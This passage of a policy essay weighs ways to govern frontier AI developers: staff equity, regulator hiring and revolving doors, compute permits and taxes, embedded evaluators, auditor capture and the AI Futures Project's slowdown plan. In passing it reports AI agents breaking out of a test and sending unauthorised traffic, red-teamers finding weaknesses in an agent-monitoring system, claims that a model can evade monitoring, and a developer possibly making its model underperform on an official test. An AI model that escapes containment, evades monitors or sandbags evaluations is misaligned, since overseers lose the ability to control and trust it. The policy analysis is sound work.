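Amodei accepts that it can, but thinks the example has less force. The disagreement therefore depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back and how much it speeds up the industry by staying ahead. Neither of them measures these effects. AISI's advert weakens one part of the case for staying ahead. It offers researchers early access to several companies' frontier models and freedom from product pressure, so at least some safety researchers can study the best models without working for a company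 that builds them.

### Shares as a stake in speed

Even people who join a company because it is careful may become less cautious once they own part of it. Suppose a researcher has $10 million in shares, and a delay would reduce their price by 5 per cent, costing her $500,000. She would break even if the delay also removed a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that would make the shares worthless.

That calculation leaves out everyone else the disaster would harm. Her shares will not always make her oppose a delay, though, since investors may welcome one.

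Shares can also discourage people from leaving in protest. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his equity when he left Anthropic in September. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her. Someone with the same worries but a family to support might have stayed and said nothing. Others stay for different reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and did not leave.

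A company could pay the people who review its safety decisions in cash rather than shares, so that they lose no money from a delay. The reviewers would then miss out on gains that could make their colleagues rich, and the company might have to pay them very high salaries to compensate. Alternatively, the company could make all staff wait many years before selling their shares. Staff would then lose money if a rushed model later caused an accident, but the company might lose recruits to rivals that let them sell sooner.

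Shares make it harder for governments to hire from companies, too. People who leave a company usually lose any shares it has promised but not yet handed over. American officials are not allowed to work on matters that affect their investments, so a recruit would often have to sell the shares she kept or avoid working on her former employer's models. NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment*, a CAISI job notice, requires new staff to disclose their finances within 30 days and every year after that.

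### What the remedies would cost

| Remedy | Effect on recruitment | Effect on career incentives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher public pay | Attracts and keeps more experts | Weakens both leniency and strictness | Money, and resentment among other officials |
| Secondments | Brings in experts quickly | Strengthens loyalty to the employer that lent them | Frequent departures and conflicts of interest |
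| Cooling-off period | Discourages applicants | Makes favours less rewarding, but skill too | Lost income for people who leave |
| Mission instead of salary | Attracts people who care about the work | Reduces the pull of a company job | A narrower range of views |

Higher pay is the simplest remedy. If the official in the earlier example earned $400,000 instead of $200,000, a change of ten percentage points in her chance of getting a company job would be worth $40,000 a year to her, down from $60,000. Giving 100 specialists that raise would cost $20 million a year before overheads, which is more than CAISI's budget and equal to about three hours of Anthropic's revenue.

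A House bill would give CAISI $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this work as Britain does. More funding is unlikely to let CAISI match the largest company offers, so higher pay would mostly help it hire and keep people who already want to work in government.

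Faster hiring would cost less, but it has its own risks. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says that rigid ranking and interview rules stall federal recruitment, though it acknowledges that they were meant to prevent favouritism. Favouritism would be a serious problem in an agency with power over a few rich companies. Britain compromised by letting AISI skip open competition within set limits, with several interviews and published lists of the more senior appointments. CAISI can already hire directly because of what its job notice calls a "severe shortage of candidates".

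Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". Its job notice allows appointments of up to four years, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also invites guest researchers. Short stays make low pay easier to accept, but they mean everyone will soon be looking for another job.

Secondment from a developer worsens the conflict of interest, because the expert knows which company she will return to. The agency would have to keep her away from that company's models, and rivals would worry about what she learned from theirs. Borrowing people from universities avoids much of this, although they may know less about how companies build their latest models. IFP considers temporary assignments too piecemeal to staff even a small version of CAISI.

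Cooling-off periods make former officials wait before they can use their government contacts. When Robert Khuzami, a former head of SEC enforcement, joined a law firm, he could not appear before the SEC on behalf of its clients for a year. But POGO, a group that monitors the US government, pointed out that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. A rule that allows such advice would do little in AI, where a company might mainly want to know how an agency's tests work.

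A stricter rule could bar officials from working for any developer for a year after they leave government. It would cost the official in the example $600,000 if she took another job at her government salary during that year. Over three years in government, that averages $200,000 a year, equal to her salary there. Her technical knowledge would also become less current. The agency could pay her salary during the wait, but she would no longer be testing models.

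Sheila Bair, a former American bank regulator quoted by PBS, wants a lifetime ban on regulators working for the financial institutions they have regulated. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a similar ban in AI would close off most of the best jobs in the field. deHaan and colleagues warn that closing the revolving door would probably force the SEC to pay more or accept weaker applicants. It would also remove the incentive they found for regulators to be tough. A better-targeted rule would stop an official from working on a company's models as soon as she discusses a job there. US law already requires something like this, but it doesn't cover an official who hopes for an offer and hasn't yet discussed one.

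Refusing to hire people who have already worked for a developer would also do harm, and little evidence supports it. In a smaller sample of SEC cases, deHaan and colleagues found no consistent difference between lawyers who had come from private law firms and other lawyers. A government that removes people like Burns for having worked at Anthropic rules out much of the talent it needs.

Governments can also offer a mission. AISI advertises direct influence on how governments and companies handle frontier AI, and Mint reports that values have often mattered more than money to the most sought-after researchers. Companies can offer a mission too, along with shares, but their appeal can fade. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February after writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head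 of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*.

A public mission can make up for low pay only if the staff's work has influence, which it won't if the agency's leaders bury their findings. An agency that recruits on its mission will also tend to attract people who already think AI is very dangerous. They may resist pressure to end a hold early, but like Rogoff's strict central banker, they may also prolong it after the evidence has changed.

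## Ways to limit the gains from control

A town that caps its taxis could auction the licences, so that the drivers' extra $100 a day went to the town. It could also let passengers inspect the traffic counts used to set the cap, or have the cap lapse every five years unless the council renewed it. Anyone comparing such designs, for taxis or for AI, can ask who decides, who receives the economic rent, who can check the decision and how the power ends. A design may do well on one question and badly on another. An auction, for example, changes who receives the rent but not who decides how many licences to issue.

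### Tradable permits

Governments often limit pollution through cap-and-trade, in which they cap total emissions and let companies buy and sell permits to emit. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a version for AI. Each year, a public body would give large AI companies free allowances for the power they use to answer customers' requests. Companies could sell unused allowances or save them for later years.

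Bornstein and Bedi model a company whose errors fall as it uses more computation, though each increase helps less than the last. If a unit of computation costs *a* dollars and an allowance to use it costs *b* dollars, in the simplest case the company uses 1/√(*a* + *b*) units. When computation costs $1 per unit and an allowance costs $3, the company uses half as much computation as it would if it needed no allowances.

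The number of free allowances does not appear in this formula, because a company that uses a spare allowance gives up the chance to sell it. As in the earlier example of 60 permits, giving allowances away instead of auctioning them changes only who gets the rent. Bornstein and Bedi prefer free allowances because they fear that companies would otherwise move abroad.

They designed their system to save electricity and help small, efficient companies, and it would not slow progress at the frontier. Because the allowances cover only work for customers, a company that ran short could move its chips to research and progress faster. The total allowance isn't fixed either, since each company's allowance depends on how much computation it already does and on a benchmark for power use. If a company doubled its computation while the benchmark tightened by 10 per cent, its allowance would grow by 80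 per cent.

Permits meant to control the pace of AI progress would have to cover research and training, and their total would have to be fixed. Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, doubts that trading them would work well. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever company emits it, but a calculation in a frontier laboratory may be far more dangerous than one in a start-up. If 20 start-ups sold their permits to the leading developer, the danger would grow even though the total stayed the same. Companies could also save permits for years and use them all on one enormous training run. Permits that expired every December would prevent this, and would also mean that nobody owned a lasting asset that gave them a reason to defend the system.

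### A cap with a tax below it

Calero is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, but suggests how a government could carry one out. The government would cap each company's annual research computing and tax it at rising rates below the cap. A separate cap on single training runs would stop a company from using its whole annual limit on one model. Calero cites an estimate that final training runs took only about a tenth of one laboratory's research computing in one year.

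Suppose a company's first 100 units of research computing are untaxed, the next 100 are taxed at $1 million each and the next 100 at $3 million each, and no company may use more than 300. A company that values another unit at $2 million will stop at 200 and pay $100 million. One that values it at $4 million will use all 300 and pay $400 million. A start-up that uses 80 units will pay nothing. The government therefore collects most from the companies that gain most from research, which are probably the ones with the largest rents.

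The cap is for dangers that might appear suddenly, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually. The tax also eases a problem that Calero calls an overhang. Chips and methods keep improving during a slowdown, so capability may jump when it ends. The larger the possible jump, the more reason companies and countries have to cheat. Under a tax, companies can do more research as it becomes more valuable to them, which reduces the overhang somewhat. But the same tax rate will then slow them less each year.

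Research computing is hard to measure because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. If a model writes practice problems that later train its successor, that work should count as research, but a company could record it as customer service. Calero would count any computation that a company controls and that benefits its research. An inspector could check the company's research figure by subtracting customers' use from total use, but only if the company reported customers' use honestly. A developer might also split itself into several companies to get several caps.

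Calero suggests a different tax to limit job losses. It would apply to customers' use of AI and rise with the model's capability. The government might take 5 per cent of revenue from ordinary models and 30 per cent from the most capable. The tax makes sense only if more capable models replace more workers, which Calero thinks the government should check before adopting it. Someone would also have to rank the models, and a developer could save a lot of money by making its model do badly on the official test. If the rate were too high, customers would switch to open models they could run themselves.

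| Design | Who decides | Who receives the rent | What is hard to check | How the limit could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctioned research permits | An agency sets the total | The government | Whether computing served research or customers | Permits lapse each year |
| Research cap with a rising tax | A legislature sets the rates, an agency the cap | Partly the government | The same, and whether companies have split themselves up | The cap rises on a published schedule |
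| Tax that rises with capability | A legislature sets the rates, an agency ranks the models | Mostly the government | A model's true capability | The legislature repeals it, but loses the revenue |

Under all three designs, the government earns more when companies do more of what it is trying to limit, as it does with its share of chip sales to China. Published rates make it harder for an official to bargain with one company but do not remove this conflict of interest. Congress could reduce it by sending the revenue to households under a fixed formula, so that the agency setting the limit would gain nothing from relaxing it.

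### Evaluators inside the company

Even if nobody profits from a limit, the people who set it can be wrong or dishonest, so outsiders need a way to check. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a developer keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks.

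Anthropic promised this in September. A few weeks later, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work under more open terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

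Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR may publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR was the only evaluator with the highest level of access, and that OpenAI had promised a similar approach.

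Some evidence suggests that outsiders with access find real problems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that an Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its survey of how people used a model was too small and poorly framed. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

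None of this gave the evaluators the power to stop anything. American bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to end an unsafe practice, while METR can only publish its objection. Banks also face far more examiners. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, who thinks six people will spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. He would judge the arrangement by whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

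The arrangement also depends on developers' goodwill, because they choose their own evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares or depend on it financially. METR has traditionally relied on donations and refused payment for its evaluations, though it has accepted free computing credits from developers. Anthropic is also working with an AI business owned by Accenture, a consulting firm that earns money by helping clients adopt Claude. Congress could make evaluations more independent by charging every frontier developer a fee and letting an agency assign and pay the evaluators.

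Congress could also give evaluators a limited power to delay training runs. If a team objected to a run in writing, the company might have to wait 14 days while a regulator decided whether to allow it. The evaluators' access would then matter even if nobody read their reports, but the company's rivals would have a reason to try to influence the evaluators.

### Auditors who compete for clients

Some researchers would leave more of the oversight to private organizations. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2023 that governments license private regulators, which would compete to oversee AI developers. The government would set the results the regulators had to achieve and check whether they did. In Dean Ball's voluntary version, a developer that meets a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models.

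Competition might make auditors faster and more expert than a government agency, and no single official could hold up a model. But developers might choose the most lenient auditor. Suppose a strict auditor has a 20 per cent chance of delaying a model and a lenient one has a 5 per cent chance. If a delay would cost $500 million, choosing the lenient auditor saves the developer $75 million on average, which is probably much more than either auditor's fee. The protection from lawsuits that Ball proposes would make an easily obtained certificate even more valuable.

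The government could take away a lenient auditor's licence, but it would have trouble identifying one by whether disasters occurred. If careful auditing left a 1 per cent chance of disaster each year and lenient auditing left 3 per cent, a lenient auditor would still have an 86 per cent chance of going five years without a disaster.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In the experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit, and the factories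 polluted less. Auditors of AI models could be assigned at random and paid centrally just as easily, as long as there were enough qualified ones, but repeating their audits would be harder because nobody can measure a model's danger with an instrument, as they can pollution.

California legislators took up parts of this idea in two bills. The original 2025 text of SB 813 let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and gave developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. The original text of AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with the state and gave the public a way to report auditor misconduct. Neither text stopped developers from choosing their own auditors, which was the main problem in Gujarat.

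### Safety talks with an official in the room

Companies could share what evaluators and auditors find in a forum that the government supervises. Lawfare suggests that Congress create a safe harbour for such cooperation or copy the antitrust exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks.

The Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct industry in emergencies, shows how supervision could work. Under one section, competitors may make an agreement if the attorney general finds that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep a record, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to let rival companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

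An AI forum could use the same rules and also publish its records after, say, six months, with dangerous details removed. It could collect reports from each company's evaluators on whether the company had kept its promises. These reports would help meet Anthropic's June condition, quoted by Lawfare, that its rivals also slow down "in a verifiable manner".

The supervising official would have considerable influence, because she could decide which topics to allow and which companies to admit. If only the four largest developers had seats, they might agree on tests that suited their own models. Smaller developers, outside scientists and customers would need seats too, or at least prompt access to the records.

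### Warning signals borrowed from banking

Basel III, the international banking standard that regulators wrote after the 2008 crisis, makes banks hold more capital when they take more risk. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar system for models that developers use internally. Higher risk scores would automatically bring more testing, tighter limits on the tools a model may use or a slower expansion of its use, so officials would have fewer chances to favour one company.

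One of Mehta's scores multiplies a model's training computation by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model acts and one for how many systems it can reach. A model with a training score of 100, autonomy of 0.8 and reach of 0.05 would score only 4. If its developer connected it to many more systems, raising its reach to 0.5, the score would rise to 40. A powerful model in a closed test could therefore look almost harmless, even though OpenAI's agents broke out of such a test. Mehta would partly fix this by setting a minimum reach for highly capable models. With a minimum of 0.25, this model would score at least 20.

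Another score counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Hours count for more if the experts are independent and have good access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with only ordinary customer access counts for a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's workings. A company that gave outside testers little access would face stricter controls.

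Companies would try to manipulate these scores, as banks did when they chose favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Basel responded with a floor that stops a bank's own method from reducing its measured risk below 72.5 per cent of the standard method's result. Under the same rule, if the standard method gave an AI model a score of 40, its developer could not claim less than 29. Mehta would also publish both scores, so that outsiders could see any large gap between them.

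A public index would show how fast the whole industry was advancing. The authority in charge could depart from the index but would have to explain its response. It would relax the controls when progress slowed, so its power would shrink without a new law. This would work only if someone could tell whether progress had really slowed or companies were hiding it.

The comparison with banking is weak in the most important respects. Banks have accounts that must balance and decades of recorded losses, while the AI scores are based on estimates that nobody has tested against disasters. A central bank can also rescue the financial system if safeguards fail, but nobody could do the same if people lost control of an AI system. Mehta accepts that the ratios might give false assurance and proposes trying them in exercises before relying on them.

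### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

Mehta also worries that an authority with reports on every company's secret models could use those reports to punish or coerce a company. The proposed protections include a legal ban on using the reports for other purposes, an oversight board, court review and a requirement that the legislature periodically renew the system. In *Locked Down*, Leicht similarly wants to divide power over AI between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between government and outsiders.

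If the Commerce Department had published its reasons, rivals could have tested their own models against the standard it applied to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. Some reasons would reveal how to misuse a model, so the full version might have to go only to a judge and a few people with security clearance.

Who has the right to appeal also affects which mistakes a regulator makes. If only a blocked developer can appeal, an official who fears being overruled will approve too much. If rivals can also appeal, they can use the courts to delay one another, much as existing hospitals object to new ones. A reasonable compromise would let anyone submit evidence but let only the developer, or a public advocate with no stake in the industry, appeal in court.

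Expiry dates help with temporary orders, because officials must produce fresh evidence to continue them. They work less well for the law itself. If Congress had to renew an AI law every two years, its members could collect contributions from both sides each time, which is the kind of rent extraction McChesney described. A longer period, such as six years, would give them fewer chances to do this, but it would also leave a bad law in force for longer.

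### The AI Futures Project's plan

In summer 2026, a week after employees of the frontier developers published their statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways for the US government to slow US AI companies. The group calls its ideas tentative, but it is confident that strong limits would be right once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median estimates for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strong limits should start sooner, but all favour trying out milder ones now.

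The simplest option is a temporary pause in improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Companies would keep earning money from their existing models, and engineers could still make those models cheaper to run. The group thinks the government could start the pause with almost no preparation.

The government could then let companies resume training, with limits on how they use their computing. At least 70 per cent would serve outside customers and at least 25 per cent would go to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Auditors inside each company would check that it kept to these limits. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data produced by other companies' AI systems, which would close two loopholes.

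Because safety research is hard to distinguish from work on capabilities, companies would have to publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used the computing set aside for safety research to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. But a company might keep its best methods out of its safety research to protect them, so the AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5 per cent and let auditors approve some secrecy.

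These shares would also shift some of the rent to customers. A company that now uses half its chips for research would have to offer much more of their output for sale, so existing models would probably become cheaper. But a percentage preserves the biggest company's advantage. If the leader had 1,000 units of computing and its rival had 400, a 5% share would let them use 50 and 20 for capabilities. Under a flat cap of 30 units, like Calero's, both could use 30. So the leader would prefer a percentage and the rival would prefer a flat cap, regardless of which was safer.

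Instead of setting fixed shares, the government could let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a much stricter version of Amodei's waiting period. The public would normally get a model before its developer could use it to build a successor. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself might accept the rule, since they would expect it to do little harm. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as helping with research.

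The group's preferred system, once the government is ready for it, would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with full access would estimate the chance that a company's work would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would average their estimates and might require each company to stay below 1 per cent a month. Unlike the fixed rules, this system would reward a company for making its work safer by letting it go faster.

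A limit of 1 per cent a month is very loose compared with other industries' standards. The AI Futures Project notes that the Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. In the group's example, the system would reduce the chance of takeover from 75 per cent under unrestricted progress to about 40 per cent, while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent risk every month, their combined risk would reach 40 per cent in about 17 months. If the slowdown stretched the dangerous period to three years, the total would be 66 per cent, so a longer period requires a stricter monthly limit.

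Competition from China limits how long the plan's controls could last. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because it would have less to copy. The United States could speed up again if China came close. The plan sets no other end date for its controls.

### A decision within weeks

Suppose the leading company asks the regulator for permission to train a successor to its best model. Its closest rival, which is three months behind, claims in a technical report to the regulator that the leader's current model can evade monitoring, and asks for a six-month delay. The regulator has four weeks to decide. The rival would profit from the delay, but its claim might be true.

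| Rule in force | May the leader train? | What the rival might lobby for |
|---|---|---|
| General pause | No, and neither may the rival | An exemption for companies that are behind |
| Fixed computing shares | Yes, but slowly | A flat cap instead of percentages |
| Only older models may help with research | Yes, with less help from AI | Lenient treatment of its own AI tools |
| Monthly risk limit | Only if the assessors' average is low enough | Stricter assessors for the leader |

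Under the fixed shares, the regulator does not have to make a special decision about the leader. If the leader had planned a three-month run on 20 per cent of its chips, the run would take a year on the 5 per cent it is allowed, even if it did no other capabilities research. The rival's report would not change this. That protects the leader from a false accusation, but also lets it go ahead if the accusation is true.

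The risk limit does take the report into account, which gives the rival more to gain from lobbying. Suppose three assessors put the leader's monthly risk at 0.5, 0.8 and 2 per cent. A simple average is 1.1 per cent, so the leader must wait. If the highest estimate counted for a fifth and the others for two-fifths each, the average would be 0.92 per cent and the leader could train. The AI Futures Project would use the same weights for every company, which helps, but the government should also fix them before anyone sees the estimates. The group warns that a hostile or incompetent government could abuse this option more easily than the others.

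Several of the other designs would make the four weeks more useful. Evaluators already inside the leading company could try to reproduce the rival's finding within days, without first having to negotiate access as outsiders would. The regulator could publish the rival's report, without any dangerous details, and require the rival's own model to take the same test.

The regulator could also make delay less profitable for the rival. If the rival is three months behind and both companies progress at the same speed, a six-month hold on the leader alone would let the rival catch up and then gain a three-month lead. If the hold covered every model more capable than the leader's current one, the rival could catch up but not get ahead. The rival would still gain from catching up, so the regulator should not treat its request for a hold as disinterested.

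The evaluators may not have an answer after four weeks, since OpenAI's engineers took about two months to understand their own agents' unauthorised traffic. The law must say in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. If the leader has to wait, its rival can hold it back just by raising doubts, but if the leader may train, it gains by making its model hard to study. When a mistake could be irreversible, a short hold on both companies is the better default, but the regulator should be able to renew it only if there are new test results to justify it.
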